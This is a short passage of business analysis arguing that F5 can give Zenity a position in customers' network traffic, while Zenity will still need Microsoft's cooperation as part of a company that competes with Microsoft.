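The evidence supports a narrower version of the second reading. Zenity could probably have stayed independent for some time, but more money wouldn't have given it a position in its customers' network traffic or better access to Microsoft's platform. F5 can provide that position, but Zenity will still need Microsoft's cooperation and will have to ask for it as part of a company that competes with Microsoft.
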